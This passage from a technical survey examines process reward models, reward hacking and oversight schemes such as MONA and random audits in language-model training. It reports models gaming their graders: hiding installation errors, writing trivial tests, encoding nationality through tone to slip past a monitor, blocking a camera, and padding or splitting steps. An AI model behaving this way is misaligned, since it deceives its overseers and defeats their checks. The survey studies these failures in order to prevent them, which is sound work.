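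The third premise fails most often in mathematics, where Uesato and colleagues expect faulty reasoning to lower the chance of a right answer. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives an example in which a model must work out whether certain bits of a random input contain an odd or even number of 1s. A model that uses a wrong bit still gets the right answer half the time, so the outcome check passes a lot of faulty reasoning. But a model that uses the right bits always succeeds, and training favors it on average, as in the bottom row of the table.

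Even in mathematics, a solution can jump to the right answer without a valid derivation. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) examines these jumps and links them to answers that the model recalls from memory. Recall lets the model get the reward when its own derivation would have failed. The evidence for memorization is correlational, so an easy problem or a guessable answer could also explain a jump.

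### Graders who see only part of an attempt

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes a closely related problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where people compare pairs of attempts and the training process infers from their choices what to reward. The paper assumes that the policy sees everything, but the evaluator sees only part of what happened and must guess the rest.

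Let J be a policy's true average return, and J_obs the average return that the evaluator would infer from what is visible. E⁺ is the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates an attempt, counting underestimates as zero, and E⁻ is the average amount of underestimation. It follows that

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

RLHF maximizes J_obs, which can go wrong in two ways. Both definitions compare the policy with a reference, here the truly best policy:

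- Deceptive inflation means that E⁺ and J_obs are both higher than for the reference policy. The policy looks better partly because the evaluator overestimates it more.
- Overjustification means that E⁻ and J are both lower. The policy corrects an underestimate, but sacrifices true return to do so.

Lang and colleagues prove a result for cases where what the evaluator sees depends deterministically on what happened. If the truly best policy is not optimal for J_obs, then any policy that is optimal for J_obs but not for J shows at least one of these failures. The learned policy has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the best policy, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger, which means that the overestimates rose, the underestimates fell, or both.

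In one of their examples, an agent installs graphics software and the evaluator reads only a log. The agent can install it normally, install it with error messages suppressed, or skip it. A silent log could mean a hidden failure or a skipped installation. Suppose that success is worth 3, a visible failure −1, a hidden failure −2 and skipping 0, and that half of all installations succeed. (These values are invented.) If the evaluator thinks a silent log means a hidden failure 20% of the time, the averages are:

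| What the agent does | True return, J | Apparent return, J_obs |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs and hides errors | 0.5 | 1.3 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.4 |

Training therefore favors hiding errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The overestimation error, E⁺, is 0.8 here. To remove the incentive, the evaluator would have to suspect a hidden failure at least half the time.

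An evaluator who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. In another example, a successful installation prints no message by default, so the evaluator suspects that the agent skipped it. The agent then learns to print a long log that the evaluator would rather not read, a problem called overjustification.

Knowing exactly what the evaluator believes doesn't always help. In the graphics example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so a learner can't infer from the evaluator's choices how much the evaluator values each case. In four small tests, Lang and colleagues tried a learner that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs. It found the best policy in three, though they consider one of those successes lucky.

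### When the grader sees the step but can't judge it

A labeler in a selective scheme usually sees the whole step. But if the labeler can't tell a sound version of the step from a faulty one, both get the same label on average, and more labels from that person won't separate them. The true reward still exists even when nobody can report it, as in a monitored MDP.

If labelers tend to trust unfamiliar notation, a policy can gain reward by putting a weak argument in that notation. If they tend to reject it, the policy can gain reward by replacing a short, sound argument with a long, conventional one. The PRM800K instruction to reject steps that need pencil and paper creates the second incentive.

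The theorem does not carry over directly, because it concerns a reward inferred entirely from the evaluator's judgments. A selective scheme also has an outcome reward that doesn't depend on what the labeler believes. That reward discourages unfamiliar faults that spoil the result but encourages those that improve it. The theorem also assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, while two labelers may understand the same step differently.

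In the installation example, even an expert can't recover the suppressed error message from the log. The most useful difference with written reasoning is that the evidence is still there, so an expert can reread a difficult step and find the fault. A second review is therefore worth more for written reasoning, as long as the reasoning reflects what the policy is doing.

### MONA removes credit from later outcomes

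MONA, the method of Farquhar and colleagues that trains agents on an overseer's approval, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. It addresses the problem at its source by stopping later outcomes from reinforcing earlier steps. An ordinary agent chooses its action at step i to maximize

r_i + expected value of (γ r_(i+1) + γ² r_(i+2) + …)

where r is the reward at each step. A MONA agent maximizes only

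r_i + A_i

A_i is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how useful the action will be later, made without seeing the outcome. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer can see why each step is a good idea.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only its current state, reward and approval. They tested this in three environments where an ordinary agent could gain by using one step to set up a hack in another.

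In the first experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. The overseer rewarded tests for being valid and correct but ignored how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that were trivial to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on separate, better tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs.

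In the second, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan using only the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow predicted the right decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's debt-to-income ratio as very low, but warned that an English teacher with identical finances had very little disposable income. Its decisions were more accurate than they could have been without information about nationality, while the MONA model got roughly the best score possible without that information.

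The researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward. The ordinary model still used coded language, probably because it rarely mentioned nationality to begin with. The outcome reward was therefore enough to produce coded language without pressure from the monitor.

The third environment is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box and then get reward for pushing both into the hole, but a MONA agent did not. Longer planning horizons made this hack more likely.

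Both methods used the same rewards in these comparisons, including the step rewards, so step grading alone did not prevent the hacks. The outcome depended on whether the later reward reached the earlier step.

### What MONA costs

MONA almost always earns less measured reward than ordinary training because it isn't designed to maximize the total. In the programming and loan experiments, the extra reward came from hacking, so nothing useful was lost. But the researchers designed those environments to contain a hack. On a task where the extra reward reflects a better plan that the overseer can't foresee, MONA loses useful performance. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

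In theory, MONA finds the best policy if the overseer has perfect foresight. If approval instead equals the future reward an expert would expect to achieve after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert. Neither result provides a way to get good approval in practice.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried to learn the approval signal. In data released with the original experiments, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes, while the MONA agent never hacked and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the ideal approval with two classifiers, one for intended behavior and one for hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best agent never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time.

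This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that nearly always fails has little opportunity to hack. Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most configurations only once. Longer training might improve the agent's performance or cause the hacking to return.

MONA also doesn't prevent reward hacks that take only one step. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognized each test and returned the expected output. Designers must keep steps small enough for the overseer to judge, and the overseer must again be able to understand them.

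### Putting the outcome reward back

Suppose a designer adds some of the later reward to an earlier step, with weight κ (kappa). Thorough tests lead to an average later reward of 0.6, and trivial tests to 0.95. The benefit of writing trivial tests is then

κ × 0.35 − (approval of thorough tests − approval of trivial tests)

With MONA, κ is zero and the model gains nothing from writing trivial tests. If the overseer rates trivial and thorough tests equally, any positive κ gives the model an incentive to write trivial ones. If the overseer rates thorough tests 0.05 higher, the incentive returns once κ exceeds about 0.14. In most of the selective schemes covered so far, κ is effectively 1 because the outcome reward applies to the whole attempt.

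MONA's protection can also disappear when approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval by having a fixed copy of the model finish the task and measuring how well it did. The trained model learned to signal nationality to the copy, and the hack returned. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels can likewise reward a step for setting up a hack, even though it grades steps individually, because those labels also depend on outcomes.

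A selective scheme could adopt MONA's rule by giving the outcome reward only to the final step. Earlier exempt steps would then earn neither approval nor outcome credit, so training would no longer reinforce faults in them that graders don't notice. For the same reason, it would also no longer teach the policy working methods that its graders don't know.

### Auditing at random

Random review is a less drastic remedy. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, describes a version that he learned from Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk. It is essentially the same idea as MONA, with audits supplying the approval:

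1. The AI thinks in a sealed environment and proposes one step, such as sending an email.
2. In a small share of cases, the developers pause and judge how reasonable the proposal looks, without carrying it out.
3. They use the verdict to train only the thinking that led to this proposal.
4. In all other cases, the step goes ahead and provides no training signal.

A few audits can be enough in this design because unaudited steps receive no reward. A selective scheme still gives the outcome reward when faults go unaudited, so its audits have to outweigh that gain.

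Suppose a fault raises the average outcome reward by 0.2, and each detection costs the policy 1. The selection rule catches 5% of such faults. Reviewers also check a random share q of the remaining steps, and recognize a fault with probability a when they see one. The fault no longer pays if

0.05 + 0.95 × q × a ≥ 0.2

so q × a must be at least 0.158.

| Share of faults that reviewers recognize, a | Share of remaining steps to review, q |
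|---|---|
| 90% | 18% |
| 50% | 32% |
| 20% | 79% |
| 10% | Even 100% is not enough |

In the last row, the fault still gains about 0.055 on average even when reviewers check every step. Checking more steps can't compensate when reviewers recognize fewer than about 16% of the faults.

Doubling the penalty lowers the required q × a to about 0.053, but also doubles the damage from false alarms. Suppose reviewers recognize half the faults in unfamiliar steps and wrongly reject 30% of the sound ones. Reviewing 32% of the steps then lowers the reward for a sound unfamiliar step by about 0.09 on average. Doubling the penalty without reducing the reviewing raises that loss to about 0.18. If reviewers reject sound and faulty steps equally often, the audits only penalize steps for being unfamiliar.

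The calculation is more favorable if the policy needs several faulty steps to gain the 0.2. With four such steps, and an independent chance of detecting each, the selection rule alone catches at least one fault in 18.5% of attempts. Random review then needs to add very little. Independence is doubtful, though, because a reviewer who doesn't understand the first fault will probably miss the other three too.

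Random selection prevents the policy from predicting which steps reviewers will check, but the policy can still learn what reviewers fail to notice. The detection rate *a* can therefore fall during training, much as penalties on flagged reasoning reduced detection. Byrnes accepts that audits train an AI to make its proposals look better than they are, but considers this far less dangerous than training it to seek power in the real world.

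Byrnes is more worried about whether auditors can understand what they review. In his example, an AI designing an airplane proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper steel. The auditor needs to know a lot about the design so far to judge whether this is useful. Byrnes concludes that a thorough audit may require redoing much of the project, so even an 18% review rate would take a great deal of work.

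### Random audits in GRPO

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tests limited audits in GRPO. A weak check provides the ordinary reward, and a stronger verifier identifies hacks in the attempts it audits. When the verifier audited only a tenth of the groups, its corrections were too few to outweigh the reinforcement of unaudited hacks.

A much heavier penalty of −11.5 helped only temporarily. The hacking rate was 2.0% around training steps 16 to 20 but reached 10.2% by steps 36 to 40. When the researchers continued training with a fresh optimizer (the component that computes the updates), the rate rose to 44.9% within ten steps.

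Audits may fail to discourage a hack under GRPO because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. Suppose all eight attempts contain the same hack and an audit catches one. Normalization again cancels the size of the penalty, so that attempt gets −2.65, the other seven get +0.38 each, and the hack gets no net discouragement. If the audit catches all eight, they get equal rewards and every advantage is zero. Audits can discourage a hack through GRPO rewards only when some attempts in the group don't contain it, so they need to start before the hack spreads to every attempt.

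Correcting the advantages directly avoids this problem. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* applied such a correction to whole groups and held hacking at 0.82% while auditing a tenth of them, although in only one run.

Another option is to audit where a hack would gain most. A pass earns a larger advantage when few attempts in the group succeed, so a hack there has more influence on training. The researchers audited the eight groups with the lowest pass rates at each training step and compared two ways of correcting the reward:

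| Groups audited | Correction | Hacking late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Eight at random | Use the strong verifier's verdict as the reward | 42.5% |
| Eight with the lowest pass rates | Use the strong verifier's verdict as the reward | 46.4% |
| Eight with the lowest pass rates | Use the paper's "reflected" penalty | 0.04% |

Targeting alone made no useful difference, but changing the penalty nearly eliminated hacking. Even when the strong verifier audited everything, using its verdict as the reward left hacking at 21.1%, 1.4% and 8.4% across three runs. The reflected penalty eliminated it. Just withdrawing a hack's reward may therefore not be enough, even when everything is audited.

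The verifier in these experiments can recognize the hacks, so the results show how much a limited number of good audits can achieve. Random review by people who don't understand the step is a less favorable case.

### How far apart checks can be

The penalty calculation treats every step the same, regardless of its position in the attempt. Emadi asks how far a step can be from the next check before that check no longer shows whether the step was good.

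In Emadi's model, each further step preserves at most a fraction η of the statistical difference between good and bad earlier steps. (This η is unrelated to the multiplier in the safety constraint.) If Δ² measures the initial difference and n is the number of observed attempts, the critical horizon is approximately

ln(n × Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million attempts and Δ² at 0.1, this gives about 110 steps when η is 0.9 and 32 when η is 0.7. Doubling the number of attempts adds only 6.6 steps in the first case and about two in the second.

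Sampling more answers to the same question helps even less, because the answers tend to share mistakes. Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between continuations of the same partial solution on GSM8K. With that much correlation, any number of continuations should in theory be worth at most about two independent ones, and the measured limit was 2.2.

Intermediate checks shorten the distance. To keep every step within the critical horizon, a solution with H steps needs at least

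H / critical horizon, rounded up, minus 1

checks before the final one. A 200-step solution needs one check when η is 0.9 and six when η is 0.7. In simulations with 20 steps and three checks, even spacing reduced the worst-case error by 40–47% compared with placing the checks early, late or at random.

If the policy can learn an evenly spaced review schedule, it can put its faults between the checks. Random review avoids this but leaves longer gaps. If reviewers check each of 200 steps with probability one in six, the longest run of unreviewed steps will typically be about 20. A sensible compromise is to check every sixth step from a random starting point hidden from the policy. Each step still has a one-in-six chance of review, and there are never more than five unreviewed steps in a row. In the penalty example, this schedule is just enough if reviewers recognize at least 95% of the faults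 in the steps they check.

Emadi's checks also test whether the whole argument is sound so far, rather than only whether the latest line follows from the one before. This takes more work, but it can reveal problems introduced in earlier steps.

But a check doesn't help if the reviewer can't interpret the state. Suppose η is 0.7 and a solution contains 40 consecutive steps that no available reviewer understands. Checks within that stretch are useless, so its first step is 40 steps from the next useful check. Judging that step would take roughly 16 million attempts, compared with the million that were enough for 32 steps.

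## Whether exempting unfamiliar steps leaves room for new methods

Designers who exempt unfamiliar steps hope to get sound reasoning by methods that the graders don't know. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly by training one policy with full step supervision and another with selective supervision, then counting the new methods each one finds. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

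### What would count as evidence

A convincing experiment would have to show that the selectively supervised policy produces solutions that meet three conditions:

- They are sound, according to a judge other than the grader used in training.
- They follow a route that is absent from the graders' examples.
- They turn up more often than under full step supervision, with the same starting model and the same compute.

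Researchers could create the second condition deliberately by training a PRM only on algebraic solutions to problems that also have geometric ones. They could then count the sound geometric solutions that each policy writes.

Most studies report accuracy, variety or Pass@K instead, and none of these can stand in for novelty. Suppose four policies each write 100 solutions to one problem. The graders' examples use routes A and B, and route C is new to them. (The figures are invented.)

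| Policy | Right by A | Right by B | Right by C | Accuracy | Chance that two right answers use different routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full step supervision | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70% | 24% |
| More accurate | 85 | 5 | 0 | 90% | 10% |
| More varied | 35 | 35 | 0 | 70% | 50% |
| More novel | 50 | 5 | 5 | 60% | 29% |

Only the last policy found anything new, but it is the least accurate and ranks second in variety. All four policies have a Pass@10 of about 99.9% or higher. *SPS* (2026) calls Pass@K "only an indirect proxy for exploration" and also measures how similar a policy's solutions are to each other. The same objection applies to VPPO's gains in Pass@128.

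Some existing methods measure novelty by comparing a solution with reference solutions. *CLAWS* (2025) uses a language model to check whether a solution is valid and then whether it is typical or creative. The criteria in *CreativityPrism* (2025) count a solution as novel if, for example, it uses geometry where the references use algebra. To test selective supervision, researchers would need to compare solutions with the PRM's training data, since a route missing from a few reference solutions can still be common in that data.

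### Whether PRMs mark down unusual solutions

PRMs certainly reject some sound steps, but the number varies widely from one PRM to another. For *Socratic-PRMBench*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions, then ran several PRMs on the 2,995 results. Skywork-PRM-7B accepted only 22.7% of the correct steps and rejected 93.0% of the faulty ones. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B had the opposite bias, accepting 90.8% of the correct steps and rejecting only 42.9% of the faulty ones. Exempting steps would spare a policy many false rejections by Skywork-PRM-7B, on familiar and unfamiliar steps alike, but far fewer by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

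The Qwen PRM's performance also varied by kind of reasoning. Its combined score for correct and faulty steps was close to 80 on solutions with errors in combining conclusions, but below 60 on those with errors in breaking a problem into parts. Li and colleagues suspect that the training data contain too few steps of the kinds on which the PRM scored poorly. That would fit the worry about unfamiliar reasoning, but the benchmark tests whether PRMs find errors and has no set of correct but unusual solutions.

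Other work finds that graders approve too much flawed reasoning. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps, partly because their training data contains more correct steps than faulty ones. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026), the graders tested, most of them PRMs, accepted 79.3% to 89.8% of sound solutions. They correctly graded only 41.6% to 67.8% of solutions that reached a right answer through flawed reasoning.

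The clearest case of PRMs underrating useful steps comes from data analysis. An agent that doesn't know a file's layout may guess a column name, get an error message and correct itself. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) collected such steps from runs that ended in the right answer and found that existing PRMs often scored them as fatal errors. This affected the choice between solutions. With 16 candidates per problem, a 72-billion-parameter mathematics PRM picked a right answer 29.1% of the time, compared with 38.0% for a simple majority vote.

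The researchers then built DataPRM, which can run code to check a step and gives 0.5 for a mistake the agent can recover from. It reached 40.9% with only 4 billion parameters. Filtering its training data more strictly made it slightly worse at 16 candidates, which they attribute to losing varied examples. However, all of this concerns false starts, such as a wrong guess at a column name, rather than new methods.

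*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) reports more relevant cases. Its automatic grader gave a low mark to a solution with a valid coordinate approach because one point was mislabeled and the grader treated everything after that error as unjustified. It also gave near-zero marks to some correct proofs that came after an abandoned attempt. These individual cases show that the problem occurs, but not how common it is.

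One audit suggests that valid alternative ideas are rare among rejected answers. *The Missing Primitive* (2026) grades answers by whether they contain the key idea of a single reference solution. In 100 answers from 12 models, all rejected by their judge, the researchers found only one with a valid alternative idea, though with a sample this small the true share could be as high as about 5%.

This is evidence against the worry, but it measures the share of rejected answers that were valid alternatives. The ceiling argument depends on the share of valid alternatives that graders reject. Suppose models produce 1,000 answers, ten of which are valid alternatives, and a judge rejects 500 answers, including five of those ten. The judge has rejected half of the valid alternatives, even though they make up only 1% of its rejections.

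### Why a PRM might prefer the common route

Bu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Biases in Post-Training*, give a theoretical reason to expect a bias against rare steps. They model reasoning as a path through a tree of statements. A common route uses only steps that the starting model takes readily, while a rare route includes at least one step it seldom takes. In their analysis, a PRM estimates the chance of success by averaging over many problems of the same type, so a step essential for a few hard problems scores below one that works for most easy ones.

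Drawing more candidates then makes the problem worse. If a common step has a 50% chance of appearing in each draw, it is missing from all 15 draws only about once in 33,000 times. The PRM therefore nearly always has a common step to rank above the rare one, even on a problem that only the rare route can solve.

The conclusion depends largely on two assumptions. The first is that the PRM's score ignores the details of the individual problem, whereas a real PRM takes the problem as input and could learn when the rare step is needed. The second is that rarer routes are right less often, which fits the paper's own example poorly. In that example, 3.9 and 3.11 can be compared either by reading the digits or by calculating, while comparing 0.8 + 3.1 with 2.11 + 1.0 requires calculating. Calculation is the rare route, yet it gives the right answer in both cases.

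Bu and colleagues also simulated a small version with one common and three rare valid routes to the target:

| Method | Common valid routes | Rare valid routes | Invalid routes | Rare share of valid routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 27% |
| PRM chooses each step from 15 candidates | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | 0.9% |
| Outcome reward, REINFORCE algorithm | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
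| Outcome reward, PPO algorithm | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 5.6% |
| Outcome reward, skipping what the model already does easily | 49.6% | 17.4% | 33.0% | 26% |
| Outcome reward, with a penalty for moving away from the starting model | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 26% |

The PRM nearly eliminates the rare routes, but ordinary outcome training removes most of them too. An exempt step receives only the outcome reward, so exemption alone might preserve few rare routes. The last two methods keep the rare routes at their original share of valid solutions but produce many more invalid ones. The table doesn't compare full with selective supervision, because the PRM row describes selection among a fixed model's outputs and the other rows describe training. "Rare" here means rare for the policy, and a method the policy uses often can still be new to its graders.

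### Whether step rewards narrow the search

Training experiments have produced conflicting results on this question. Researchers often track entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, the entropy of a policy trained with outcome rewards alone fell to about 0.12 after 200 training steps, and the policy stopped improving. When DataPRM's grades made up half of the reward, entropy stayed near 0.18 and the reward kept rising. Pass@3 also increased, which it did not do with outcome rewards alone. Grading every step seems to have kept the search wider in this experiment.

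Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, got the opposite result from a very similar mixture. They added the average PRM score to the outcome reward on mathematics problems. Entropy fell quickly towards zero, and the policy wrote long, repetitive solutions that raised its average PRM score. *Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) describes another way reasoning can narrow, in which models learned to give careful, conservative analyses that the PRM scored highly and then drew the wrong conclusion.

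The PRM probably explains part of the difference. DataPRM could run code and gave half credit for recoverable mistakes, while the PRM in *Beyond Correctness* could only read. The tasks and weights also differed. The earlier *Rewarding Progress* (2024) proposes rewarding a step for how much it raises a second model's chance of success, and reports better exploration in both search and reinforcement learning. How the grader scores a step may therefore matter as much for exploration as how many steps it grades.

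Ye and colleagues also tested something close to selective supervision. Their method, PROF, samples extra solutions and uses the PRM only to decide which of them to train on. Among right answers, it keeps those with the highest average step scores. Among wrong answers, it keeps either a random selection or those with the lowest scores. The reward itself depends only on the outcome. These are the average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

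| Starting model | GRPO | All step scores added to the reward | PROF, wrong answers kept at random | PROF, wrong answers kept by score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.2% | 35.3% | 40.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.9% | 47.3% | 50.6% | 51.7% |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 23.6% | 15.7% | 25.4% | 22.7% |

This is decent evidence that limited use of a PRM can beat adding its scores everywhere, but it is not evidence of novelty, and the filter could easily work against new methods. In a sample of the 7B model's correct answers from before training, 26.3% contained flawed reasoning, according to a Claude model. Dropping the lower-scoring half removed 65.9% of the flawed solutions. Out of 1,000 correct answers, this removes about 173 flawed solutions and 327 sound ones, or 44% of the sound solutions. If the PRM gives low scores to sound but unusual solutions, they will mostly be among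 the 327. Ye and colleagues warn that a biased PRM could make the filter discard "diverse but valid solutions".

### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping PRMs

A developer can also avoid the problem by using no step grades, as DeepSeek did in January 2025. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of several AI projects, DeepSeek's researchers objected that steps are hard to define and judge, that a PRM risks reward hacking, and that it needs a retraining pipeline. These objections are practical, and none is that PRMs suppress unfamiliar reasoning. Another result from the project supports the worry about reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that training against a reward model for helpfulness also produced reward hacking, with worse performance on complex reasoning.

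Later work has most weakened the objection that steps are hard to judge. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained a grader without step labels. It reasons about a solution, labels each step and predicts whether the final answer is right, but training rewards only the final prediction. Because checking the steps helps it predict the outcome, it gets better at both. With 3,200 training solutions, a 4-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of 85.2 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for a PRM 18 times its size.

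Such a grader is promising for unfamiliar steps because its training never rewards agreement with a human who may not know the method. But ProcessBench doesn't test that advantage, and the approach depends on step errors usually showing up in the result. On agent tasks, where step errors show up in the result less reliably, the same model's accuracy at finding the first error rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

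DeepSeek returned to learned graders in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), which trains a language model to verify proofs and rewards a proof-writing model when its proofs score well with the verifier. A further check on the errors the verifier reports greatly reduces the number of false reports. That could help unfamiliar proofs, which are likely to be wrongly marked as flawed.

The objections about reward hacking and defining steps still apply. The collapse that Ye and colleagues observed was reward hacking. *ScalePRM* (2025) also reports the step-splitting seen with VPPO. Some step-based rewards led models to keep adding steps, while another led them to put the whole solution into a single step.

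### When a machine can check the steps

In formal mathematics, an unfamiliar step needs no exemption. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, accepts an inference if it follows from fixed logical rules, even if no human has seen the method before.

On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), before anyone could have read it all. Reading one line per second without a break would have taken more than six months.

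Human understanding of a proof can come separately from its formal verification. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence used an AI system to prove the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing theory. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that the proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through and understood it. The proof is not evidence for a particular reward scheme, because the certificate doesn't show how developers trained the model.

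A proof checker removes the main reason to grade proof steps during training. Bu and colleagues treat Lean's result as an outcome reward, 1 for an accepted proof and 0 otherwise. This reward is not biased against unfamiliar methods, though in their simulation outcome rewards still favoured common methods.

A proof checker also leaves several things unjudged:

- **The statement.** People still have to confirm that the formal theorem matches the conjecture they care about. That usually takes far less reading than the proof.
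- **The purpose.** A valid proof can be useless, and a valid step can contribute nothing.
- **Safety.** An agent could produce a perfect proof after copying private files from the server it was using. The certificate covers only the proof.
- **Informal reasoning.** Lean never checks the chain of thought that came before the proof, so it cannot detect a harmful plan there.

Many tasks have no automatic checker like Lean. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that these include much of what matters in practice, such as open-ended questions and complex work by agents, where several outcomes may be acceptable. Tests can check programs automatically, but only on the cases someone thought to include.

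### Letting the model explain itself

Defenders of full step supervision have a good reply to the ceiling argument, which is that a grader can approve a method they hadn't thought of if they can follow the model's explanation. For example, factoring 8,051 takes some work, but it is easy to check that 83 × 97 = 8,051. On this view, an approval-based scheme such as MONA is limited to what its overseers can understand with help, which is much more than what they already know.

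The reply is right that "unfamiliar" need not mean "impossible to assess". How far it goes depends on whether explanations help graders tell sound steps from faulty ones, or just make them approve more. Take 100 unfamiliar steps, of which 80 are sound and 20 faulty, and suppose graders respond in one of these ways:

| Situation | Sound steps approved | Faulty steps approved | Faulty share of approvals |
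|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 16 | 2 | 11% |
| Explanations that clarify | 64 | 2 | 3% |
| Explanations that merely persuade | 64 | 8 | 11% |

Persuasive explanations let through four times as many new methods and four times as many faults. The extra faults are a concern because a polished presentation can hide serious errors. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, 80% of the 20 largest grading disagreements in one comparison involved proofs with a sophisticated presentation and fundamental logical errors. Reference solutions helped graders notice such errors, but a new method has no reference solution. Graders also have trouble spotting gaps. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, they correctly judged only 18% to 49% of solutions that had the right answer but lacked part of the reasoning.

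Explanations also take time to check, and some methods may have no short one. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed a version of the Riemann proof with only 76,000 lines, but reading even that at one line per second would take 21 hours. Training requires grading a great many attempts, so a scheme can't spend anything like that long on each one.

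Requiring an explanation from the start can also prevent a policy from learning a new method at all, because the policy has to learn to use the method and to explain it at the same time. Suppose a policy tries a new method in 1% of its attempts and explains it well in a tenth of those. In 10,000 attempts, graders approve the method 10 times and reject it 90 times, so the step rewards discourage it on balance.

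For reasoning that does no harm by itself, it makes more sense to leave unfamiliar steps ungraded at first and request an explanation only if the attempt passes the outcome check. If 40 of the 100 attempts with the new method succeed, graders have 40 explanations to read and none for the 60 failures. The scheme could then add approved explanations to the PRM's training data, so that the method is no longer unfamiliar. If an action might delete the only copy of a file, however, the explanation has to come before the agent acts.
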